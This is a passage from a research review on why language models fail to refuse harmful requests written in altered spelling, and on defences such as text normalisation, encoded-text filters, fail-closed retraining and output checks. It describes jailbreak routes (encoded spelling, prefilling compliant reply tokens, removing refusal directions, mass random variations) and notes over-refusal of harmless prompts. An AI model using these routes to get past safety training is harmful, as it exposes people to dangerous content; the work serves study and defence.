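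Independent studies of recent models also leave the question open. Claude Opus 4.8 scored low on encoded instructions in the study by Latif and colleagues, but this does not establish that it refused them. Maddula leaves frontier models to future work. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 with ordinary typing errors but measured only task accuracy. With thinking mode on, the model's accuracy fell by an average of 14.7 percentage points when the text contained keyboard errors, the largest drop among the frontier systems tested.

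No published result appears to isolate how often current frontier models comply with harmful requests written in leetspeak or with transposed letters. Anthropic and OpenAI already test both harmful and harmless requests in ordinary spelling. They could rewrite the same requests in altered spelling and report the results for both, along with how well the model understood them.

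## Why refusal can lapse after the meaning is recovered

After Li and colleagues taught Llama 3 8B a new form of writing, the model usually understood requests written that way but often failed to refuse the harmful ones. The failure probably occurs somewhere between understanding a request and choosing a reply. Researchers look for it in the model's activations, the numbers that make up each token's residual stream at each layer.

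### The refusal direction

The best-known way to find refusal in these numbers comes from Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They gave 13 open chat models 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. They recorded the activations at the tokens just after each instruction, which mark the end of the user's turn and the start of the model's. At a given layer and token, the refusal direction is the difference between the average activations for the two kinds of instruction, scaled to a length of 1:

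$$\hat{r} = \frac{\mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}}{\|\mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}\|}$$

Real activations have thousands of numbers, but two are enough for an example. Suppose the harmful average is (3, 1) and the harmless average is (0, −3). The difference is (3, 4), which has a length of 5, and dividing by that length gives the refusal direction, (0.6, 0.8). A new request's score is the sum of its numbers, each multiplied by the matching number in the refusal direction. A request at (2, 1) scores 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.0, close to the harmful average's 2.6 and far from the harmless average's −2.4.

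Every layer and token position gives a different candidate direction. Arditi and colleagues chose the one that best switched refusal off when they removed it and on when they added it, with little other change in behaviour. Removal subtracts the part of each activation that lies along the direction, as Yang and colleagues did to delete recovered words. Models that normally refused nearly all harmful requests largely stopped refusing when the direction was removed, and they refused harmless requests when it was added. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. These interventions are stronger evidence than the averages alone, which could reflect any difference between the two sets of instructions.

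Later work found that more than one direction controls refusal. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) found regions of activation space, with up to five dimensions, in which every direction controls refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals for safety reasons and refusals because the model lacks an ability, and found a distinct direction for each. But steering a model along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. The paper attributes this to a core shared by all kinds of refusal, with extra features for each kind. The refusal direction is therefore a useful summary, but a drop along one direction doesn't prove that every route to refusal has failed.

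### Harmfulness and refusal as separate signals

Models usually refuse harmful instructions and accept harmless ones, so the difference between the two averages could reflect a judgement of harm, a decision to refuse, or both. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) separated the judgement from the decision by studying harmful instructions that a model accepted and harmless ones that it refused.

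One study compared a model's activations at two tokens. At the last token of the user's instruction, activations for harmful instructions the model accepted resembled those for harmful instructions it refused, so they mainly reflected whether the instruction was harmful. At the last token of the whole prompt, which comes after the markers that end the user's turn, activations for accepted harmful instructions were closer to those for accepted harmless ones, and so mainly reflected whether the model was about to accept or refuse.

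Zhao and colleagues then gave the model harmless instructions, each followed by a question asking whether the instruction could cause harm. The model had to answer "Certainly" or "No". Adding the harmfulness direction to the activations for these instructions changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". The second result is harder to interpret, because "No" can also be a refusal. In an online post and discussion about the work, *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, the researchers acknowledge that the refusal direction may act shallowly, by directly eliciting refusal words.

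The distinction matters for altered spelling because a model might fail to detect the harm, or detect it and still not refuse. Zhao and colleagues found that some jailbreaks weaken the refusal signal while the harmfulness signal stays high. Fine-tuning a model to accept harmful instructions also had little effect on its harmfulness signal. According to *HARC* (2026), different kinds of attack suppress one signal or the other before the model starts writing. Neither pattern can therefore be assumed for altered spelling.

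Even in ordinary spelling, the harmfulness signal depends on a request's wording. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, wrote each of 647 harmful requests at three levels of explicitness, keeping the intent the same. Given eight attempts at each version, Gemma 4 31B answered 12 of the blunt requests and 340 of the indirect ones at least once. For the 344 requests that it refused when blunt but answered in a softer version, the harmfulness reading fell by 3.8 standard deviations, based on the spread among harmless prompts, and the refusal reading fell too. Softer wording leaves more to infer, whereas altered spelling can keep every word, so the two may work differently. But the result makes it less surprising that a change of form could weaken the signal.

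### Probes and patching in the new writing

Li and colleagues looked for this weakening in Llama 3 8B. They used probes, simple classifiers that score each request's harmfulness from the model's activations at one layer. They trained the probes only on plain-text requests, half of them harmful and half matched harmless ones, then applied them without retraining to requests in the new writing.

They measured success by AUC, the area under a curve that plots correct detections against false alarms. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing gives 50%. If three harmful requests score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 and two harmless ones score 0.5 and 0.1, the harmful request scores higher in five of the six pairs, and the AUC is 83%.

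| Text | Layers | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 16–20 | about 99% |
| New writing | 0–7 | about 50% |
| New writing | 16–20 | about 80% |

The model's middle layers therefore still carried some information about harm in the new writing, but the plain-text probes detected it less reliably. The model may have had just as much information but represented harm along a different direction, which a probe trained on plain text would miss. A second probe trained on the new writing would help to settle this.

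Llama refused nearly all the harmful plain-text requests and answered most of the harmless ones, so a probe trained on them could have learned to detect refusal instead of harm. A lower AUC in the new writing would then partly reflect Llama's lower refusal rate. AUC also measures only the order of the scores. If every score fell by the same amount, the AUC would stay the same, even though the signal for harmful requests might have become too weak to trigger refusal.

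To test whether the change in activations caused the harmful answers, Li and colleagues used activation patching, as Busigin and Pinter did for split words. They ran Llama on a harmful request in plain text and saved selected outputs from early feed-forward blocks and middle attention layers. They then ran the same request in the new writing, with the saved outputs in place of the usual ones. In the model adapted on harmless examples only, the rate of harmful answers fell from 52% to 2%. With a tenth of the adaptation examples harmful, it fell from 68% to 8%. (The starting rate of 52% is higher than the 40.3% average in the behavioural tests.)

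The plain-text activations can prevent most harmful answers, even when the request is in the new writing. Li and colleagues conclude that the new writing engages the model's usual safety processing less strongly, and that this contributes to the harmful answers. They don't claim to have found the complete mechanism.

However, the patch replaced whole activations, which carry not only a signal of harm but also the English words, the topic and the fact that the text is ordinary English. Any of these might prompt a refusal. A more specific test would transfer only the part along the harmfulness direction and compare the effect with that of an equally large patch in a random direction. It would also count refusals separately from harmful answers, since a patch can lower the rate of harmful answers by making the model write nonsense.

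### A probe that recognised the questions

Zhang and colleagues had a similar result but withdrew it. They fitted a harm direction to plain-text requests and applied it to the same requests in disguised characters. The direction separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly in all four models, which suggested that the models still represented the harm but did not use that information.

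But Zhang and colleagues had fitted the probe's direction to every request, then tested it on disguised versions of those same requests. When a model can decode the disguise, its activations for a disguised request resemble those for the original, so the probe could therefore have succeeded by matching individual requests. On requests left out of the fitting, the AUC fell to between 0.618 and 0.811, below each model's AUC on new plain-text requests.

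Even these figures may overstate how much the probe detected harm. The harmful requests were longer on average, and character count alone gave an AUC of 0.654, higher than the weakest probe's. A standard significance test did not catch such problems. In related work with another probe, 14 of 15 encodings passed a test against randomly shuffled labels, but only two did clearly better than encodings the model couldn't read.

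Li and colleagues avoided the main fault by fitting their probes on separate pairs of requests, and their harmless requests were about as long as the harmful ones. Their 80% is close to the top of Zhang and colleagues' corrected range, although the models and forms of writing differ. Zhang and colleagues think their corrected figures suggest a weakened signal, but say they can't be sure with only 100 requests of each kind and no intervention.

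### Four explanations

The evidence so far is compatible with several explanations of why refusal lapses. They predict different results in experiments that researchers could run.

| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| The harm signal is weaker | Harm readings fall most for the requests that the model answers, and restoring only that signal restores refusal |
| The signal is present but unused | Harm readings stay high while refusal readings fall, and the model says the request is harmful if asked |
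| Refusal depends on surface patterns or the first output words | Changing the form of the text or the start of the reply changes refusal, even with the same harm reading |
| Post-training covers too few spellings and divisions into tokens | Adding refusals in one form helps in that form and similar ones, but much less elsewhere |

More than one of these explanations can be true. Narrow training is a possible cause of the failure, and the other three describe what might go wrong inside the model as a result.

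Li and colleagues' probes and Zhang and colleagues' corrected results most directly support the explanation that the harm signal is weaker in altered text. Karne found the same pattern with softened requests in ordinary English, where the model's harm readings were much lower for requests it answered than for those it refused. But none of these studies restored only the harm signal in altered text, so the weaker signal may not be the main reason refusal lapses.

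The evidence that a model may compute a refusal signal without using it comes from requests in ordinary spelling. In *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, Zhong and Li (2026) made Llama 3.1 8B more compliant by adding a direction associated with a compliant personality. Its refusal rate on harmful requests fell from 97.4% to 1.6%, although more than half of its replies were incoherent rather than helpful. Adding the refusal direction at an earlier layer raised refusals only to 2.6%, whereas adding it at two later layers raised them to 65.5%. Removing the personality direction at layer 20 brought refusals back to 96.8%, while removing a random direction at layer 22 had no effect. Zhong and Li infer that the model had still computed the refusal, but a later process kept it from affecting the reply.

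A model's activations can also carry information about harm after it has started to comply. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the tokens that normally open a model's reply into the middle of harmful answers. The activations at these tokens separated harmful from harmless text well, and better as the answers got longer. The same kind of unused information might be present when a request's spelling is altered, but researchers would have to test this. A simple first test would be to ask the model whether a disguised request could cause harm. The question itself draws attention to harm, so a correct answer would show only that the model can judge the harm when prompted to.

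Llama 3.1 8B refused most harmless requests in ordinary spelling when a sentence described them as encoded, so something other than harm must have triggered those refusals. The trigger could be surface patterns, and a model that relies on them may also fail to refuse harmful requests when the usual patterns are absent.

Refusal may also lapse because of how the reply begins. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) argues that safety training mainly changes the probabilities of the first few output tokens, so that a model opens with a refusal. If the model opens any other way, the training does little to stop it from complying. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes this as a known property of current models. A reply in an unfamiliar form of writing doesn't begin with the tokens of "I cannot", so the training may have less influence on it.

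One of Li and colleagues' results counts against a strict version of this idea, in which only the first few tokens of a reply matter. When Llama restated each request in English before answering, most of its refusals returned, even though the reply then began with a restatement instead of a refusal. Perhaps the model treated the English sentence as a new request and the text after it as the start of a new reply. This would fit a broader dependence on familiar text.

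If refusals lapse because safety training was too narrow, adding refusals in the new writing should help much more than adding refusals in plain text. Li and colleagues found this when they added each kind to Llama's adaptation data. Safety training may be too narrow even for correctly spelled text. Geh, Shao and Van den Broeck (2025) argue in *Adversarial Tokenization* that it centres on the canonical tokenisation, while models still understand other ways of splitting the same text into tokens.

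The range of the safety examples can't be the whole explanation, though. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) gave the same safety training to 150 small models and measured how often each failed to refuse each of about 3,200 adversarial prompts. Failure rates across the prompts correlated at 0.984 between models from the same pretraining run, but at 0.811 between models from separate runs that used the same data and differed only in their random starting values and data order. What a model learns before safety training therefore affects where its refusals fail. These prompts mostly tested persuasion and framing rather than spelling, and the models had only 1 billion parameters. Still, Li and colleagues' internal results for one model may not hold in detail for another, even one trained on the same data.

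### Does word recovery leave time for refusal?

A model processes each token in a fixed number of layers, so if it recovers a disguised word only in a late layer, fewer layers remain to detect harm and prepare a refusal. No one seems to have tested whether this causes harmful answers, and the argument below is an inference from separate experiments.

When correctly spelled words are split into unusual pieces, the model should rebuild them early enough to recognize a harmful request. Llama 2 7B mostly rebuilds even six-fragment words by the seventh of its 32 layers. In Llama 3 8B, which also has 32 layers, plain-text probes separate harmful requests from harmless ones almost perfectly in layers 16 to 20. If the two models work on a similar schedule, the words are mostly rebuilt about nine layers before that range begins.

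Models may take longer to recover the meaning of more heavily altered text. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Llama by adding a small set of weights to each layer, so they could switch off the adaptation in some layers and keep it in others. They then measured how often Llama could convert the new writing to plain text and how many exam questions it answered correctly.

| Layers with the adaptation switched off | Text decoded (%) | Questions answered correctly (%) |
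|---|---|---|
| None | 85.3 | 57.0 |
| 0–7 | 2.3 | 0.0 |
| 8–15 | 67.7 | 11.3 |
| 16–23 | 70.0 | 24.3 |
| 24–31 | 74.3 | 36.0 |
| 8–31 | 48.7 | 17.3 |

Decoding depended most on the early layers, but using the decoded text also required changes throughout the rest of the model. Some of the understanding may therefore happen in the layers where the model normally detects harm.

Recovering words in late layers doesn't by itself explain harmful compliance, because it should make helping harder too. When Llama 3.2 3B received text as single letters, it recovered many words too late to use them in answering questions. Late recovery would weaken refusal more than helpfulness only if refusing required the words earlier than answering does. This is possible if refusal depends mainly on the first output words, whereas an answer develops over hundreds of tokens, and the model runs through all its layers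 again for each one. But the extra passes also give the model more chances to detect harm, especially if it replies in ordinary English.

The probe results are also inconclusive. If the harm signal were only delayed, it would eventually become as clear in the new writing as in plain text. It was still weaker in layers 16 to 20, but Li and colleagues give no figures for later layers. If the AUC rose to about 99% there, delay would become a much more plausible explanation. A more direct test would use leetspeak or transposed letters in a model that needs no adaptation, and record the layer at which the model recovers the important words of each request. It would then check whether late recovery predicts harmful answers among the requests the model understands.

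## Normalising text, detecting odd spelling and retraining

If a model stops refusing harmful requests because they look unfamiliar, a developer can restore their ordinary spelling before the model receives them. Li and colleagues' results suggest this would help, since their models again refused most harmful requests once the requests were restated in English. Programs that restore standard text are called normalisers, and each kind reverses only some alterations.

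### Unicode's normal forms

Computers can store the same character in different ways. "Ç", for example, can be a single code or a "C" followed by a cedilla. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2026) defines four standard ways to remove such differences. NFC and NFD only merge different codes for the same character, while NFKC and NFKD also remove differences of style, such as superscripts, joined letters and extra-wide letters. NFKC turns "𝐦𝐮𝐬𝐞𝐮𝐦" into "museum", so it would undo the bold letters that Mistral could not read in Zhang and colleagues' tests.

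NFKC leaves a Cyrillic "е" unchanged because it is a letter from a different alphabet, not a styled version of the Latin "e". *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) tested NFKC on a program that detects AI-written text. Homoglyphs fooled the detector 41% of the time, both before and after NFKC. None of the four Unicode normalisation forms changes text containing only basic Latin letters, digits and common punctuation, so they have no effect on transposed letters, ordinary leetspeak, missing vowels or Base64.

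The Unicode Consortium warns against applying NFKC and NFKD blindly, because they can remove distinctions that matter. For instance, NFKC turns 2⁵ into 25, which would give a student the wrong answer to a mathematics question.

### Look-alike tables

To handle homoglyphs, a program needs a table of characters that look alike. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2025) provides a large one, meant for comparing names such as web addresses. The program removes invisible characters from a name and replaces each remaining character with a standard one chosen to represent its look-alikes. If two names give the same result, called a skeleton, people could confuse them. "Paypal" in Latin letters shares a skeleton with a version containing a Cyrillic "а", and "scope" shares one with a string written entirely in Cyrillic.

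Skeletons are meant for comparing strings and make poor replacement text. They replace the digit 1 with a lower-case L, so "Gate 11" becomes "Gate ll". Removing invisible characters can also change a word's meaning in some languages. One example in the standard is a Persian word that means "a letter" with an invisible character in the middle and "names" without it.

Shill and Nandi (2026), in *Attacking Only Half the Data*, compared the full Unicode table with a table of 47 pairs for removing homoglyphs from text before it went to nine detectors of AI-written text. The small table worked better, although it removed 61.8% of the homoglyphs and the full table removed 98.0%. With the full table, the detectors did not regain their accuracy, and four of them misclassified more unaltered human text as AI-written. The small table caused no such increase. Combined with NFKC and the removal of invisible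 characters, it restored the detection of homoglyph text to between 86% and 104% of the normal rate.

The same clean-up exactly restored 97% of the documents containing invisible characters, but only 31% of those containing homoglyphs. Most of the remaining homoglyph documents were very close to the originals.

Normalising text can also help safety classifiers. *Baszta* (2026) describes a Polish classifier with a normaliser that reverses homoglyphs, leetspeak, odd spacing and repeated letters but leaves numbers and web addresses alone. Six kinds of alteration changed 8.7% of the classifier's decisions on average, and the normaliser reduced this to 3.0%. For homoglyphs alone, it reduced the figure from 5.5% to zero. The researchers wrote both the alterations and the program that reverses them, and they acknowledge that the test doesn't cover attackers who adapt to the defence.

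These results come from classifiers, so they don't show how much more often a chatbot would refuse. They suggest that a system could limit the damage to honest users by normalising a copy of the request for the safety check and giving the model the original, so that the mathematics student's exponent is preserved.

### Spelling correction

A program that corrects transposed letters has to guess the intended word. "Muesum" has one obvious correction, but "nnie" could be "nine" with two letters swapped or "Annie" without its first letter. In leetspeak, "fa1l" could be "fail" or "fall".

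Some misspellings produce another real word. If someone scrambles "trial" into "trail", a program that looks for unknown words won't flag it. Context helps with "The judge opened the trail", but "The trail starts on Monday" makes sense with either word, so no program can tell from that sentence alone which one the writer meant.

The table shows what each method can be expected to restore, based on how it works.

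| Altered text | NFKC | Look-alike table, invisible characters removed | Spelling correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 𝐦𝐮𝐬𝐞𝐮𝐦 (bold letters) | yes | yes | not needed after NFKC |
| musеum (Cyrillic "е") | no | yes | usually |
| mus·eum (invisible character at the dot) | no | yes | usually |
| mus3um | no | no | usually |
| muesum | no | no | usually |
| trail, for "trial" | no | no | only if the context decides |
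| msm | no | no | rarely |
| bXVzZXVt ("museum" in Base64) | no | no | no, but a decoder restores it exactly |

Correction is less reliable than these single-word examples suggest. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* found that neither spell-checking nor asking a model to repair the text consistently restored accuracy on reasoning tasks. A corrector can also damage correct text by replacing an unusual name or technical term with a common word.

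### Counting characters per token

A developer who can't restore the text may still be able to detect that it is unusual. *Broken-Token* (Zychlinski and Kainan, 2025) proposes a filter that uses only the tokeniser. Common words become single long tokens, while encoded text breaks into many short ones, so the filter divides the number of characters by the number of tokens and flags text that falls below a threshold. In the paper's example, GPT-4o's tokeniser turns a 613-character passage of English into 128 tokens, about 4.8 characters per token. After a simple cipher replaces each letter with another, the passage is the same length but takes 294 tokens, about 2.1 characters per token. The threshold for this tokeniser is 2.92, so the filter passes the original and flags the encoded version.

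The researchers took 19,816 English prompts from seven public collections and encoded each one in five ways, including leetspeak and Base64. The filter distinguished encoded prompts from ordinary ones with 99.1% to 99.9% accuracy across four tokenisers. They apparently chose the thresholds using the same prompts, so accuracy on new text may be lower. The filter adds almost no computation, because the prompt has to be tokenised for the model anyway.

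Zychlinski and Kainan do not report false alarms separately, but the filter probably flagged between 0.4% and 1.2% of ordinary prompts. Its total error rate was 0.2% to 0.6% in comparisons that each had equal numbers of ordinary and encoded prompts. For each tokeniser, accuracy was the same for four of the five encodings, which suggests that nearly all the errors were ordinary prompts wrongly flagged. The false-alarm rate would then be about twice the total error rate.

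Even such a low false-positive rate matters when encoded text is rare. If 1,000 of a million messages are encoded, the filter would catch nearly all of them but would also flag about 4,000 to 12,000 ordinary messages.

The filter would probably miss light transposition, which the researchers did not test. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, swapping two letters in one word out of ten lengthened the average problem from 59 tokens to 62. The same increase would lower the ratio in the example from 4.8 characters per token to about 4.6, still well above the threshold. The filter might or might not catch heavier scrambling. "The muesum oepns at nnie." has 25 characters, so with GPT-4o's threshold the filter would flag it at nine tokens (2.8 characters each) but not at eight (3.1).

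The filter can also examine a few tokens at a time to find a short encoded passage inside ordinary text. Zychlinski and Kainan give an example but don't measure how often this method flags harmless names or product codes.

Chinese and Arabic text normally has few characters per token, so the filter mistakes it for encoded English. To fix this, the researchers run a second tokeniser, from the older and mostly English GPT-2, which often splits a single Chinese character into several tokens. This identifies text in other scripts so that the filter can treat it separately, but the researchers didn't test encoded text in those scripts. Hindi in Latin letters may be harder to handle, because it uses the English alphabet but not English words.

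They didn't test source code either. Code is full of symbols and abbreviated names, which may lower the ratio, and programmers also have honest reasons to paste Base64. The reported accuracy measures only whether the filter recognises encoded text, so flagging a programmer's harmless Base64 counts as a success. The encoded prompts in the test came from ordinary collections, on subjects such as science and a video game. A developer who blocked everything the filter flagged would refuse harmless encoded requests as readily as harmful ones. The filter would do less damage if the developer used it to decide which text to decode or check more carefully.

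### Detectors that use the model's activations

Another kind of detector checks the model's activations for signs of malicious content. Ordinary typos can disrupt it even when the model understands the message. *Latent Undertow* (David, Fomin and LeVi, 2026) tested a probe on Llama 3.1 8B for detecting prompt injection (text with instructions meant to take control of a model). About three common typos per message lowered the share of malicious prompts the probe detected by 12 percentage points when the threshold was set to flag 1% of harmless prompts.

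A typo rotated the vector that the probe uses by 43 to 56 degrees at the altered token, but most of this effect disappeared within about ten tokens. David and colleagues therefore added a short fixed text after the user's message and applied the probe there. This reduced the loss to 0.6 points, compared with 3.7 points when they instead trained the probe on altered examples. A detector may therefore need to judge a misspelled word only after the model has processed more text.

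### Fail-closed alignment

Retraining changes the model, whereas normalisers and detectors leave it as it is. In *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, Coalson and Hong (2026) call ordinary refusal training "fail-open", because removing one refusal direction is often enough to make a model comply. They retrain the model to be "fail-closed", so that refusal no longer depends on a single internal signal and the model should still refuse when some signals are missing.

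Their training repeats three steps, up to ten times.

1. Find a direction in the activations whose removal stops the current model from refusing.
2. Add it to a list, and remove every direction on the list from the activations whenever the model processes a harmful training prompt.
3. Train the model to refuse those prompts anyway, while keeping its answers to harmless prompts close to the original model's.

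The removal in step 2 is

$$h \leftarrow h - QQ^{\top}h$$

where *h* is an activation and the columns of *Q* are perpendicular vectors of length 1 that cover all the directions on the list. Suppose an activation has three numbers, (2, 1, 3), and the list covers the first two. Removal leaves (0, 0, 3), so the model has to learn to refuse using the third.

In Llama 3 8B, removing all ten directions after training raised the rate of harmful answers only from 0% to 1%. The same removal raised the rate to 97% in a comparison model whose training had removed just the newest direction each time. The repeated removal during training evidently created refusal signals that could replace one another.

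Coalson and Hong then tested harmful requests with the vowels removed. The table also gives the share of 50 harmless prompts that each model answered. These prompts are spelled normally but resemble harmful requests.

| Model | Harmful answers, vowels removed (%), before → after | Borderline harmless prompts answered (%), before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.5 → 0.0 | 72 → 46 |
| Llama 3 8B | 9.0 → 0.0 | 98 → 92 |
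| Gemma 2 2B | 4.0 → 0.0 | 98 → 88 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 1.0 → 0.0 | 100 → 76 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 3.0 → 0.5 | 94 → 96 |

The average rate of harmful answers fell from 3.5% to 0.1%. With 200 requests per model, the total across all models fell from 35 harmful answers to one, and 18 of the 35 came from Llama 3 8B. The starting rates were low, though above the average of 1.9% in ordinary spelling. Base64 and a simple letter cipher had produced almost no harmful answers before the training, so there was little to improve.

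The test included no harmless requests with the vowels removed and did not check whether the models understood the requests, so the retrained models may have recognised more of the harm or just become quicker to refuse odd text. The last column gives some reason to suspect the latter, because four of the five models refused more borderline prompts in ordinary spelling. The share of everyday harmless prompts they answered fell by less than two percentage points.

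The trained models did worse on a test with repeated attempts. It used up to 7,200 random variations of each harmful request, with changes such as shuffled letters and altered capitals, and counted the requests that got at least one harmful answer. The training reduced this share from 98% to 14% in Llama 2 7B and from 82% to 12% in Gemma 2 2B. Someone who can try thousands of variations still succeeds with about one request in eight. A model's failure rate on a single altered version greatly understates this risk.

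### The training stages of Tülu 3

Ordinary post-training may also improve refusal of disguised requests. Zhang and colleagues compared three versions of Tülu 3 8B, which the Allen Institute published at successive stages of training. The stages were supervised fine-tuning, preference optimisation using pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning with rewards for answers that a program can check.

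The table gives refusals per 100 requests and the harm gap.

| After this stage | Plain, harmful | Plain, harmless | Plain, gap | Homoglyphs, harmful | Homoglyphs, harmless | Homoglyphs, gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 100 | 45 | 0.55 | 99 | 79 | 0.20 |
| Preference optimisation | 96 | 17 | 0.79 | 90 | 61 | 0.29 |
| Reinforcement learning | 96 | 16 | 0.80 | 94 | 48 | 0.46 |

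The harm gap grew by 0.25 in plain text and by 0.26 in homoglyph text. Training therefore helped with disguised text too, but the shortfall compared with plain text hardly changed, from 0.35 to 0.34. Partway through training, the shortfall had widened to 0.50 because preference optimisation increased the harm gap mainly in plain text.

Nearly all the improvement came from fewer refusals of harmless requests. Tülu's training data include harmless requests chosen to reduce over-refusal, which may explain this. Refusals of harmful homoglyph requests fell from 99 to 94, so a test with only those requests would not have shown the improvement.

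Closing the shortfall probably requires training on refusals in the altered spelling itself, which helped Llama far more than training on plain-text refusals did in Li and colleagues' experiments. Developers who add such examples should avoid normalising the training data. *DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026), a paper on detecting AI-written text, found that normalisation helped when the detector was in use, but normalising the training text removed the altered examples the detector needed to learn from.

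### Reasoning before answering

A model that reasons before it answers could work out the ordinary spelling and then judge the request. Li and colleagues' restatement experiment is the best evidence for this.

Reasoning without such a step doesn't necessarily help a model cope with misspellings. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, GPT-5.4 was almost equally accurate on clean text with thinking mode on and off. With keyboard errors in one word out of ten, its accuracy fell by 14.7 points with thinking on and 9.3 with it off. With swapped letters, it fell by 8.7 and 5.0 points. These results come from reasoning tasks, so they don't show how thinking affects refusal, but they make it risky to assume that a reasoning model will correct the spelling on its own.

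The same paper suggests why damaged spelling is hard to overcome once it has reached the model. Typos change the tokens and draw the model's attention towards the broken fragments. When the researchers gave Llama 3.1 8B the clean tokens' vectors but left its attention misdirected, it regained 56% of the accuracy it had lost on mathematical problems. Correcting only the attention made its answers worse, while correcting both recovered 71% of the lost accuracy. Restating the text in correct spelling gives the model clean tokens only if it decodes the text correctly, and the restatement makes every answer longer and slower.

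### Checking the answer

A final check can examine the answer before the user sees it. Models often reply to misspelled English in normal English, so the checker may not need to decode the disguised spelling.

A separate check on the finished text is useful because it would work the same way however the reply began, whereas retraining doesn't always stop a model that has already begun to comply. Coalson and Hong began the models' replies with the first 5 to 25 tokens of a compliant answer. Their training reduced harmful answers from 49.6% to 21.7% on average, but Llama 3 8B still gave them in at least 83.5% of cases, though it had given none in response to requests without vowels.

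The check is harder when the model answers in altered spelling, as Li and colleagues' models did. The checker has to decode such answers, but if it decodes everything, it will garble answers in ordinary English, as the scoring software in Latif and colleagues' tests did. The checker should therefore examine both the original answer and any decoded version.

A strict checker can also block a great deal of harmless text. Zhang and colleagues decided not to rely on an attack judge that would have done this, and they point out that a guard's false-alarm rate on plain harmless prompts does not measure its rate on disguised ones. For example, Oblakov and colleagues' guard flagged five times as many harmless requests when they were typed in the wrong keyboard layout. Developers who publish false-refusal rates for their filters would need to include harmless text in altered spelling to show how often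 the filters wrongly block people who write that way.
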